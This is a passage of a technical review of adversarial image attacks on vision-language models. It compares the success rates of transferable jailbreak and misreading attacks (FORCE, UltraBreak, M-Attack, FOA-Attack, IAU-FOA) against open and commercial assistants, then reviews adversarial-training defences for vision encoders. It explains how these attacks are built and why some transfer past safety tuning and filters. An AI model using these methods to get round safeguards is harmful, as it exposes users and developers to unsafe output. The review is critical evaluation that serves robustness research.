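Lin and colleagues tested the two corrections separately on one target, Idefics3, with 100 harmful requests. They allowed 100 different images per request and counted the request as a success if any of them worked. An image worked if the reply contained no standard refusal phrase and a classifier called HarmBench judged the reply harmful.

| Attack | Success rate on Idefics3 (%) |
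|---|---|
| Output-level baseline | 53 |
| With the layer term | 55 |
| With the frequency term | 59 |
| With both | 64 |

The layer term's two-point gain is indistinguishable from noise. If the researchers had tested each version on a separate random sample of 100 requests, the standard error of the difference would have been about seven points. They used the same requests for both, which makes the comparison more precise. But even if the layer term gained two requests and lost none, the best case, two chance changes would go in the same direction half the time.

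Adding the layer term to the frequency term raised the rate by five points. If the addition gained five requests and lost none, a result that lopsided would occur by chance about one time in 16. If it also lost some, the evidence is weaker still. The layer term may help, but this experiment does not establish that it does.

The evidence for the two corrections together is stronger. FORCE beat the plain attack in 22 of 24 combinations of target and request set, and tied in the other two. On a set of 520 requests, it raised the success rate on LLaVA-1.6 from 35.2% to 43.8%, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. With InstructBLIP as the surrogate, it raised the rate on Idefics3 from 50% to 66%.

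The starting image matters about as much as the corrections do. Starting from a plain grey image instead of a photograph of a panda raised the baseline's success rate on Idefics3 from 53% to 64%, the same gain as both corrections gave. FORCE reached 83% from the grey image, so the corrections still help, but the rates are also sensitive to choices unrelated to layers.

For the open models, Lin and colleagues also ran an output-level attack with random transformations, which is a stronger baseline than the plain attack. The table gives success rates in per cent on the same 100 requests, first with one image per request and then with 100.

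| Target | Plain, one image | FORCE, one image | Plain, 100 images | Plain with transformations, 100 images | FORCE, 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 53 | 55 | 84 | 92 | 92 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 26 | 26 | 61 | 65 | 69 |
| Idefics3 | 36 | 42 | 53 | 62 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 11 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 3 | 10 | – | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | – | 2 |
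| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | 2 |

FORCE beats the output-level attack with random transformations by at most four points, and ties it on two of the five open targets. As on classifiers, most of the gain over the plain attack does not require intermediate layers. Momentum is less useful here, and lowers the success rate on LLaVA-1.6 from 61% to 49%.

*Dissecting the Safety Circuit*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, also reports that jailbreaks transfer better when an attack acts on the intermediate features involved in safety.

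### Newer and commercial targets

Both attacks succeeded far less often on Qwen2.5-VL, Llama 3.2 Vision and the commercial models than on the older open models. On GPT-5, for example, FORCE raised the success rate from 1% to 2%, even with 100 images per request. Across Lin and colleagues' three sets of requests, seven of FORCE's nine success rates on commercial models were in single digits. The other two, 10% and 19%, were both on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

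Lin and colleagues report an average improvement of 70% on commercial models. This figure averages relative gains, so a rise from one success to two counts as 100%. In absolute terms, the mean success rate rose from 4.1% to 5.4%. They acknowledge that FORCE is not yet a practical attack on these models.

They attribute the resistance to early fusion, arguing that few pixel changes have a useful effect once a model has converted the picture into tokens. But Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision have separate vision encoders, so they are not early-fusion models by An and colleagues' definition. Nobody outside the companies knows the commercial models' full designs. Better safety tuning is at least as plausible an explanation.

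*Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher average success rates for FORCE on two newer open models, 66% and 75%. It includes no plain output-level attack on those models for comparison, so the results do not show what the layer term contributes.

### Why the baseline succeeds so often

FORCE's plain baseline is the same kind of output-level attack that Schaeffer and colleagues found did not transfer, yet it succeeded on 53% to 84% of requests with the three older open models. The success rates in the two papers largely measure different things, a problem that Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue makes many comparisons of attack success rates invalid.

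The number of tries explains part of the gap. With one image per request, the baseline's success rates on the three models were 26%, 36% and 53%. Repeated tries can turn even rare compliance into a success. If a model gives a harmful answer to some request 1% of the time, whatever the image, the chance of at least one such answer in 100 independent tries is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

The two studies also judged replies differently. Schaeffer and colleagues used a graded rating of how harmful and useful a reply was, whereas Lin and colleagues used only the HarmBench classifier's yes-or-no verdict and the absence of a refusal phrase. Schaeffer and colleagues also tried the HarmBench classifier, but left out its results because its verdicts often differed from their own reading of the replies.

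The largest problem is that some of these models comply without any attack. Lin and colleagues compare FORCE with other attacks but do not report how often the targets answer the same requests with an ordinary image. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026), which also used a HarmBench classifier, does report these no-attack rates for its own tests. LLaVA-1.6 gave harmful answers without an attack to 21% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard collection, and to 80% of those in SafeBench, another collection. FORCE's plain baseline succeeded on 35% of AdvBench with LLaVA-1.6 after 100 tries per request, so compliance that needs no attack could account for more than half of that rate.

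Weak safety tuning probably explains this compliance. LLaVA-1.6 belongs to a generation of open models whose developers added vision to a language model with little or no further safety training. Schaeffer and colleagues note that this process can also weaken the language model's existing safety tuning. On the better-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, Cui and colleagues recorded no harmful answers to AdvBench without an attack, and FORCE's plain baseline succeeded on only 1.5% of requests.

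In one robustness test, Lin and colleagues added random noise to FORCE's images, as strong as the attack's perturbation budget, and the success rate on Idefics3 fell only from 64% to 62%. They take this as evidence that the attack is robust, but the rate would also barely change if many of the successes did not depend on the details of the perturbation. Trying an ordinary image 100 times would have helped to separate the two explanations.

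Schaeffer and colleagues had raised similar objections to an earlier claim of transfer by Niu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*. That study counted any reply that did not begin with a listed refusal phrase as a success, even if it was nonsense, and did not report success rates without an attack. Its success rates often differed by about five points between conditions, while Schaeffer and colleagues saw swings of about ten points on many models from random sampling alone. They also gave the target model the request from one of the study's examples of a transferred jailbreak, without the image, and got an almost identical reply.

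The two sets of results can therefore both be right. Schaeffer and colleagues found that an adversarial image adds almost nothing to a model's ordinary behaviour, while Lin and colleagues measured how often at least one of many attempts produces a harmful reply, which happens often on weakly tuned models. Schaeffer and colleagues also required one image to work for all requests, whereas FORCE's objective concerns a single request. This difference probably matters less, because Rando and colleagues' images for single requests also failed to transfer.

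### Restricting the image instead

Cui and colleagues' own attack, UltraBreak, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, takes the approach suggested by Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about freedom. It uses one surrogate, Qwen2-VL, and a single image for all requests. Its objective is based on the model's output rather than an intermediate layer, and the image is a visible pattern rather than an imperceptibly altered photograph.

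Cui and colleagues attribute the attack's transfer between models to two changes. First, they restrict the image by transforming it at random during the search and penalising abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. Second, they reward replies with roughly the intended meaning instead of demanding exact words. The restrictions produced patterns that resemble letters. The researchers think many models recognise these patterns because the models have learned to read text in pictures.

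They tested each change by removing it. UltraBreak also rewords the requests, and on LLaVA-1.6 the reworded text succeeded 91% of the time without an image. The table therefore omits LLaVA-1.6 and averages the other three targets, Qwen-VL-Chat, Qwen2.5-VL and GLM-4.1V. The figures are the percentages of AdvBench requests whose replies the classifier labelled harmful.

| Version | Surrogate | Average of three other models |
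|---|---|---|
| Reworded text only | 10.2 | 4.3 |
| Without the image restrictions | 63.3 | 13.1 |
| Without the meaning-based objective | 57.7 | 23.9 |
| Full attack | 72.7 | 45.9 |

Here the image clearly increases compliance in models that seldom comply without it, so a jailbreak can transfer from a single surrogate to an unrelated model. The restrictions matter most. Removing them lowers attack success by less than 10 points on the surrogate but by 33 points on the other models, as one would expect if they mainly prevent overfitting.

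Cui and colleagues also argue that the meaning-based objective helps by smoothing the loss. However, they found that the image restrictions improved transfer considerably despite making the loss rougher, which complicates sharpness as an explanation. The two papers may be describing different things. Roughness across a wide range of images makes a good one harder to find, whereas Lin and colleagues examined how quickly the loss rises close to a finished image.

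UltraBreak's advantage disappeared on stronger models. On a set of requests that excluded the most harmful ones, GPT-5 gave harmful answers 24% of the time without an attack and 26% with UltraBreak. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate fell from 30% to 20%. Without the no-attack figures, the rates under UltraBreak could have been mistaken for evidence of transfer. Cui and colleagues attribute the loss of advantage to the size of these models, since larger models also resisted better in their tests on open models.

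## Tests on commercial assistants

FORCE and UltraBreak gained little or nothing on commercial assistants, but misreading attacks often succeed against them. Outsiders can send these assistants pictures and questions but cannot see their weights, their filters or when they were last updated. Each result therefore describes the whole service as it behaved when tested.

### How the tests score a wrong description

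Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduced M-Attack, the augmented baseline in SGHA-Attack's tests, in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*. They paired each photograph with an unrelated guide picture and altered the photograph until random crops of it resembled the guide in the embeddings of three CLIP encoders. The assistant under attack then described the altered photograph and the guide, and a language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1.

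Let D(x) be the assistant's description of picture x, s the similarity rating, x′ᵢ the altered photograph and gᵢ its guide. The attack success rate over N pairs is

$$\text{ASR}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\, s\left(D(x'_i),\, D(g_i)\right) > \tau \,\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the rating exceeds the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. An attack succeeds when the assistant gives a wrong description that the attacker chose, not when it provides harmful help.

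The March 2025 M-Attack paper tested the attack on 100 photographs, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and a threshold of 0.3. M-Attack succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 and 94% on o1. The "over 90%" in the paper's subtitle refers to these three models. The attack succeeded 78% of the time on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 37% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The threshold of 0.3 for success is generous because, under the judge's instructions, a rating between 0.3 and 0.5 means that two descriptions share only a general theme. Only higher ratings mean that they share a subject. When Li, Zhao and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 photographs, 86.8% of attempts on GPT-4o passed 0.3, but only 61.4% passed 0.5. Nearly three in ten of the successes therefore shared only a theme with the guide.

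A separate check compared GPT-4o's descriptions with keywords that people had assigned to each guide picture, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". The descriptions matched at least one keyword 82% of the time, at least half 54% of the time and all of them 13% of the time. The attacker can usually control roughly what GPT-4o describes, but seldom the whole scene.

Unlike most jailbreak rates, these rates include almost no successes that would have happened without an attack, because descriptions of two unrelated pictures rarely resemble each other. In a later test of six commercial assistants, the weakest attack's success rate never exceeded 0.2% at a threshold of 0.5.

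### FOA-Attack and its second attempt

M-Attack matches only the encoder's summary of the picture. FOA-Attack, introduced by Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025) in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*, also matches the patch features. It groups each picture's patches into a few clusters, finds the pairing of clusters that requires the least total change, and moves the paired clusters closer together. It also gives more weight to surrogates where the attack is progressing slowly.

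The May 2025 paper used 1,000 image pairs, with the same three surrogates and perturbation budget as M-Attack. The researchers raised the main threshold to 0.5 and also reported results at other thresholds. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Threshold | M-Attack, GPT-4o | FOA-Attack, GPT-4o | M-Attack, Claude 3.5 | FOA-Attack, Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8 | 94.8 | 17.9 | 28.4 |
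| 0.5 | 60.3 | 75.1 | 6.0 | 11.9 |
| 0.7 | 38.8 | 57.9 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| 0.9 | 4.7 | 11.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 changes the success rate on GPT-4o more than switching attacks does. With the threshold fixed, the measurements are reproducible. M-Attack's rates on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 at thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 are within 1.5 percentage points of those Li, Zhao and colleagues found on 1,000 photographs.

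Results agree much less when the test changes. At a budget of 8/255, the M-Attack paper reports 82% success on GPT-4o, while the SGHA-Attack paper reports 4% for the same attack. In the SGHA-Attack test, an attack succeeded only if the reply matched the attacker's caption. The M-Attack test had a looser threshold, but that cannot explain the whole gap, because half of GPT-4o's descriptions in that test matched at least half of the keywords. The guide pictures also differed, and the implementation may have too.

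The patch features may explain little of FOA-Attack's lead over M-Attack. If an attack fails, FOA-Attack tries again with more clusters, which presumably requires querying the target model. On a set of 100 images, M-Attack succeeded 73% of the time on GPT-4o. FOA-Attack succeeded 76% of the time with one attempt and 81% with two. The three-image lead with one attempt could easily be due to chance.

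The researchers also removed the patch features, which lowered the rate on GPT-4o from 81% to 76% and the rate on Claude 3.5 from 16% to 12%. FOA-Attack had scored the same lower rates with patch features and a single attempt. Without patch features there are no clusters to increase, so this version probably had only one attempt too. If so, the second attempt accounts for the whole difference.

### Later assistants

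In October 2026, some of the same researchers reran both attacks on newer assistants and introduced a successor, IAU-FOA, in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026). IAU-FOA loosens the pairing for clusters that have no good counterpart, and varies the picture's brightness and colour balance during the search. GPT-4o scored the results, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a success.

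The first four rows of the table are from May 2025, and the rest are from 2026. Each rate is a percentage measured on 1,000 image pairs at a budget of 16/255.

| Assistant | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 75.1 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.8 | 77.3 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 | 44.8 | 53.4 | – |
| Claude 3.7 | 8.9 | 15.8 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.9 | 29.6 | 67.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.5 | 35.0 | 69.6 |
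| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.9 | 34.0 | 77.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.5 | 58.1 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 61.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | – | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 81.2 |

M-Attack's success rate fell by more than half between GPT-4.1 and the two newer GPT models, but rose sixfold between Claude 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. With this attack, Anthropic's assistants went from the hardest to mislead to the easiest. But the 2026 tests also used five surrogates instead of three, including DINOv2 and a small vision-language model, and asked for descriptions of at most 25 words. The new surrogates may resemble Claude's encoder more closely, which could explain the rise.

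Whatever the cause, a rate measured on one generation of assistants is a poor guide to the next, and it can be too high or too low. None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so the older rates can't be assumed to apply to them.

The results for IAU-FOA are better evidence than those for FOA-Attack that patch features help. On 100 image pairs, IAU-FOA's average success rate over six commercial assistants was 85.5%. Removing the patch features lowered it to 69.2%, and removing the brightness and colour changes lowered it to 67.5%. The number of clusters stayed fixed, so a second attempt with more clusters cannot explain the effect of removing the patch features. The version without patch features kept the random image changes, so the baseline was also augmented. The rate fell on every assistant, by 12 to 26 points.

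The 100 pairs seem easier than average, since IAU-FOA and the two strongest competing attacks all scored about ten points lower on the full 1,000. Jia, Qin and colleagues had also chosen some of IAU-FOA's settings by its success on these six assistants, which an attacker relying purely on transfer could not do. In August 2026, they tested five more assistants that they had not used to choose the settings. IAU-FOA averaged 66.7% on those five, compared with 45.2% for the best competing attack, so its lead does not depend on the tuning. The experiment did not compare features from different depths, so it does not show that the encoder's earlier layers matter.

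### Visible content and harmful help

Most of the evidence on harmful help comes from a different kind of image, one containing writing or pictures that anyone can see. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (Chen, Dawoud and colleagues, October 2026) examined four published families of attack that use such images. It used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test collection, and five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o-mini scored each reply from 0 to 1 according to whether the model refused and how specific and convincing its answer was. A score of at least 0.5 counted as a successful attack.

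GPT-4o gave harmful help for 1.3% of the requests when they came as plain text, for none when they came with an unrelated, harmless picture, and for 28.4% when they came with one family of attack images. The increase therefore came from the attack images and not merely from attaching a picture. Many studies of invisible jailbreaks omit the harmless-picture control.

Success rates depended heavily on the combination of attack and assistant. The attacks' success rates ranged from 0% to 83% on GPT-4o and from 0% to 32% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two versions of one attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-4o but at most 2% of the time on Claude. Another attack succeeded about equally often on both.

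An indirect comparison suggests that visible content matters more than invisible noise. Chen and colleagues left out attacks that compute a perturbation, so their study does not compare the two directly. FORCE, however, succeeded on at most 2% of its main test requests to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models, requests and judges all differed, but the visible attacks had much higher success rates.

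UltraBreak's patterns are plainly visible, yet they gave no clear advantage on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, so visibility alone does not explain the results. A more likely explanation is that the picture conveys meaning. In the attacks that Chen and colleagues studied, the text is innocuous and the image helps to convey the harmful request. The assistant may read the picture correctly but fail to recognise the request that the picture and text make together. An invisible jailbreak like FORCE's leaves the request in plain text, where safety tuning is usually strongest, and has to stop the assistant from refusing. If this is right, the two kinds of attack exploit different weaknesses, and the success of one is weak evidence that the other will succeed.

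Chen and colleagues tried to find out which property of a visible image matters, but mostly could not. On Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, replacing scenes related to the request with scenes made for other requests lowered the success rate by 11.9 points, but the same change had no statistically significant effect on the other four models. A seemingly minor detail can matter more than the property under study. On another open model, two versions of one attack that differed in padding and borders had success rates 19 points apart.

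The judge adds further uncertainty, since it agreed with human labels 80% of the time and its rates differed by up to 18 points from those of a judge from outside OpenAI. Differences of a few points between these attacks therefore mean little, but the gap between 80% and 2% is reliable.

### What developers test

Developers can see their own weights and filters, but their published image tests usually don't measure transfer. In its report on GPT-5.2, OpenAI describes giving the model disallowed combinations of text and images and measuring how often the output was not unsafe. GPT-5.2 did about as well as its predecessors, and some apparent failures on images concerning self-harm were errors by the automatic grader. Such a test measures whether the model refuses ordinary harmful requests that include a picture. It provides evidence about transfer only if the testers used pictures computed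 on another model.

Outside evaluators have also tested deployed models directly. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) covers seven systems, using standard benchmarks and established jailbreaks for text alone, text with images, and image generation. Testing several companies' models under one protocol makes the results easier to compare than those of separate studies, which can differ in their judges and requests.

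Good results in such tests are only limited evidence of robustness. OpenAI notes in the GPT-5.2 report that another set of its adversarial tests overstates robustness, because it can include only attacks the company already knows about. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar caution about its alignment tests, warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The same reasoning applies to tests with images.

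### What outsiders cannot separate

A commercial service may resize or compress a picture before its encoder processes it. The language model then writes a reply, and a filter may block the request or the reply. An outsider sees only the final output. A failed jailbreak could mean that resizing or compression removed the perturbation, that the perturbation did not affect the encoder, that the language model refused anyway, or that a filter blocked the attack. The cause matters because, if only a filter stopped the attack, the same image might work on a product that uses the model without that filter.

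Misreading tests are somewhat easier to interpret, because a filter has little reason to block a description of a harmless picture. They also give some clues about the encoder. When Li, Zhao and colleagues left out one of M-Attack's three surrogates, the attack's success rate fell from 26% to 3% on Claude 3.5, but only from 95% to 91% on GPT-4o. Leaving out a different surrogate lowered the rate on GPT-4o to 66%. The two services evidently process pictures differently, though the difference could be in the encoder or in how each service prepares the image.

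M-Attack succeeded in 35% of attempts on Claude 3.7 with extended reasoning and 37% without it. Li, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the reasoning works only on text and that both versions use the same vision components. That would explain why extended reasoning made little difference, since the language model would be reasoning about false features. Only Anthropic can confirm that the components are the same.

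The layers of safeguards are harder to tell apart when a request is harmful. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra's safeguards combine trained refusals, classifiers that monitor the system, and later detection of misuse. In the company's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak rate measured on the older model would therefore be a poor estimate for the newer one, at least for that kind of request. OpenAI also applies stricter measures to accounts it considers higher-risk, so two researchers could send the same image to the same model and get different results.

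A cleaner experiment would need a developer to offer one model with two levels of safeguards. If researchers sent the same images to both versions, any consistent difference in the responses would come from the safeguards, because both versions would share the same encoder and language model. The comparison would work only for kinds of harm that the two versions treat differently.

Safeguards can also change while the product's name stays the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 appeared on 9 June, and a correction two days later refers to the "initial version" of some of the safeguards. Anthropic published that change, but when a company does not, outsiders can detect a change only by sending the same images again. The close agreement between the two M-Attack tests on GPT-4o in 2025 suggests that nothing important changed between them. Researchers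 seldom repeat jailbreak tests in this way, so a fall in success rates could reflect a more robust model, a new filter or a block on one known image.

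## Adversarial training of the vision encoder and of the whole assistant

Outsiders cannot tell which part of a commercial assistant stopped an attack. With an open model, researchers can replace or retrain one part and attack the result with full access to its weights. Several groups have used open models to test whether adversarial training, the best-established defence for image classifiers, also protects assistants. In the classifier benchmarks, feature-level attacks rarely transferred to adversarially trained models.

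### Training on the worst perturbation

Ordinary training lowers a model's loss on the images as they are. Adversarial training lowers it on the worst version of each image that the perturbation budget allows:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} J_\theta(x + \delta,\, y) \right]$$

θ stands for the model's weights, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel value. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem. The trainer approximates it with a few steps of the iterative gradient-sign attack, then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. The trainer repeats this process, computing each new attack against the latest weights.

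The training objective covers only perturbations within the budget ε, and a more thorough search may still find a harmful one within that budget. Clean accuracy usually falls too because, in Ilyas and colleagues' terms, the model has to stop relying on features that help with ordinary photographs but that a small perturbation can reverse.

### Encoders that can replace CLIP

The least compute-intensive way to apply adversarial training to an assistant is to retrain only CLIP's image encoder and put it into a finished model. The projector and language model stay unchanged, so the new encoder must represent ordinary pictures almost as the old one did.

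TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps CLIP's text encoder fixed and uses it to turn the name of each ImageNet class into a caption embedding t_k. The score for class k is the cosine between that embedding and the image's features, s_k = cos(g(x′), t_k), and the loss is the usual classification loss on the adversarial image:

$$-\log \frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) identifies two weaknesses in TeCoA's loss. It protects the image's relation to one fixed list of captions but may distort its relation to others. It also does not depend on the length of the feature vector. If training doubled every vector, the loss would not change, but an assistant's projector would receive numbers twice as large as those it was trained on.

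Their own method, FARE, uses neither captions nor labels. It keeps a frozen copy of the original image encoder, g₀, and trains the new encoder g to reproduce the copy's features for the clean image even when its own input is adversarial:

$$\min_g \; \sum_x \; \max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \left\lVert g(x') - g_0(x) \right\rVert_2^2$$

FARE's inner step is almost the same as NRDM, the 2018 attack that pushes features as far as possible from their clean values. Since the encoder's output is a middle layer of the assistant, FARE in effect trains against an intermediate-layer attack. If the loss reached zero, the new encoder would match CLIP on clean images, and no permitted perturbation would change its features.

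Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that staying close to CLIP's features preserves their relation to every caption, not only to the ImageNet ones. For any caption embedding t,

$$\left| \cos(g(x), t) - \cos(g_0(x), t) \right| \;\le\; \frac{2}{\lVert g_0(x) \rVert_2} \, \left\lVert g(x) - g_0(x) \right\rVert_2$$

If CLIP's feature vector has length 10 and the new one differs from it by 0.5, its cosine similarity with any other vector can change by at most 0.1. The training consisted of two passes through ImageNet and took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP originally.

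Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, argue that distances between high-dimensional vectors are a poor guide to meaning. They instead minimise −cos(g(x′), g(x)), which trains the encoder g to give the adversarial image x′ and the clean image x features that point in the same direction. Both sets of features come from the encoder being trained, so no frozen copy keeps it close to the original CLIP. Like TeCoA's loss, this one ignores the length of the feature vectors.

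This loss has a trivial solution, in which the encoder gives every image the same features. Hossain and Imteaj try to prevent it by splitting the loss into two halves and treating one of the two feature vectors as a constant in each half. But in their published formula, the two halves together have half the gradient of the unsplit loss, so the split changes the size of the update but not its direction. A more likely reason that Sim-CLIP avoids the trivial solution and stays compatible with existing projectors is that its training starts from CLIP and is short.

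### What the replacement gains and costs

Schlarmann and colleagues put the encoders into LLaVA-1.5 without retraining anything else and ran white-box misreading attacks on the whole assistant. The table gives CIDEr scores for COCO captions and percentage accuracy on VQAv2 questions. The budget beside each encoder's name is the one used to train it.

| Encoder | COCO, clean | COCO, attacked at 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, attacked at 4/255 |
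|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 31.7 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 23.0 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 30.5 |

FARE keeps much more of LLaVA's clean performance than TeCoA does and is about as robust. But under attack, the stronger FARE encoder still loses more than half of its score on both tasks. Clean performance drops most on reading, where accuracy on TextVQA fell from 37.1% with ordinary CLIP to 27.6% with the stronger FARE encoder.

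Forcing an assistant to produce one exact sentence is harder than degrading a caption, and the defence worked better against this attack. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, LLaVA repeated the attacker's text in all 150 attempts with the ordinary CLIP encoder and in none with the FARE encoder trained at that budget.

A score under attack depends as much on the attack as on the encoder. Hossain and Imteaj report a score of 83.5 on COCO for LLaVA-1.5 with a FARE encoder, while Schlarmann and colleagues report 40.9 for the same kind of encoder at the same attack budget, probably because Hossain and Imteaj used a much weaker attack. Hossain and Imteaj also found Sim-CLIP more robust than FARE in most comparisons, but in a later test with a stronger attack, Sim-CLIP was slightly less robust on average.

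### A linear test for other robust encoders

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) report that later test in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They argue that staying close to CLIP limits how robust an encoder can become. This is plausible because if CLIP distinguishes two breeds of dog partly by a pattern that invisible noise can reverse, a new encoder that uses that pattern to reproduce CLIP's features cannot also keep those features stable under attack.

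Robust encoders without this restriction already exist, but an assistant's projector and language model have to be trained again to use them. Malik and colleagues therefore devised a cheaper test to find out which encoders are worth the effort. Let r be the robust encoder and g₀ ordinary CLIP. They train a single matrix W to map one set of features onto the other:

$$\min_W \; \mathbb{E}_x \left[ 1 - \cos\left( W r(x),\, g_0(x) \right) \right]$$

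They then classify images by comparing W r(x) with CLIP's caption embeddings and measure accuracy under an attack with a budget of 1/255. An encoder does well only if a linear map can recover CLIP-like meaning from its features, even under attack.

Two very large encoders, AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, did well. Their developers had trained them adversarially on captioned web images and then on ImageNet. Four encoders trained adversarially on ImageNet alone did much worse.

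Malik and colleagues put both AdvXL encoders and one of the ImageNet encoders, a ViT-B/16, into LLaVA, and the ranking stayed the same. That is encouraging, but the test covered only three encoders, and the one that failed was also much smaller and was trained on far less data. They conclude that training on images with text matters more than scale alone. However, they did not test an encoder with equally large adversarial training on images without text, which they would have needed to separate the effect of text from that of scale.

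### Retraining LLaVA around a robust encoder

The best results came from two encoders, AdvXLCLIP-L and the larger AdvXLCLIP-H, which were adversarially trained on captioned web pictures but without the later ImageNet stage. AdvXLCLIP-H scored somewhat higher on captions, but Malik and colleagues used AdvXLCLIP-L for their main experiments because it is the same size as LLaVA's standard encoder. They trained LLaVA-1.5 with this encoder in the usual two stages.

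The table shows CIDEr averaged over two captioning datasets and accuracy averaged over four question-answering datasets. The attacks used 500 images from each dataset. The white-box attack had a perturbation budget of 8/255, used several correct answers as labels, and was rerun at higher numerical precision on images where it had failed. The FARE and Sim-CLIP versions in the table were trained with a budget of 4/255.

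| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4 | 13.1 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8 | 22.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, then adversarial tuning of LLaVA | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

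Under attack, AdvXLCLIP-L beats FARE by 28 CIDEr points and 11.7 percentage points, and it also does better on clean images. Retraining the language model does not explain the gain. When Malik and colleagues also fully fine-tuned the language model with each encoder, FARE scored 18.0 on COCO under attack and AdvXL-G scored 47.1.

It is less clear that closeness to CLIP held FARE back. The ViT-B/16 did not have to stay close to CLIP and did worse than FARE, so removing that restriction is not enough by itself. AdvXLCLIP-L also had web-scale adversarial training, while FARE had two passes through ImageNet, so the amount of adversarial training could account for most of the difference between them.

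The robust encoders have weaknesses that average scores on clean images don't show. On COCO, the most severe loss of contrast lowered AdvXLCLIP-L's caption score by 95% compared with the mildest, while ordinary CLIP's fell by 31%. For fog, the drops were 61% and 14%. The undefended encoder may therefore work better for a camera used in bad weather.

A developer also cannot keep ordinary CLIP's strengths by using both encoders side by side, because the attacker needs to corrupt only one of the two sets of features. Under a simpler attack at 8/255, LLaVA scored 75.6 on COCO with AdvXL-G alone, 10.9 with AdvXL-G and ordinary CLIP together, and 8.4 with CLIP alone.

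### Adversarial tuning of the assistant

The last row of the table adds adversarial training of LLaVA itself. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) had already combined the two steps in *Double Visual Defense* by adversarially pretraining a CLIP model from scratch and then tuning LLaVA on adversarial images. They reported that robustness improved by about 30% in captioning and 20% in question answering over earlier models.

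Malik and colleagues separated the steps. Their inner search looks for the perturbation that most raises the loss on the correct answer, and the update changes the projector and language model but not the encoder. Starting from AdvXLCLIP-L, this raised scores under attack by 1.9 CIDEr points and 4.3 percentage points, and lowered scores on clean images by 4.0 and 2.5. The captioning gain of 1.9 is not far above the variation between training settings, since training with one or five attack steps instead of three changed the attacked score by about a point.

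The same procedure made the assistant worse when it started from ordinary CLIP. The clean caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and clean accuracy on questions fell from 54.6% to 36.5%. Performance under the strongest attack was already near zero, but under a milder attack at 4/255 the caption score also fell, from 9.6 to 3.3. This is probably because an attack on ordinary CLIP replaces nearly all the information about the picture in its features, so the language model has to give correct answers from features that no longer contain them. It may then learn to rely less on the picture altogether.

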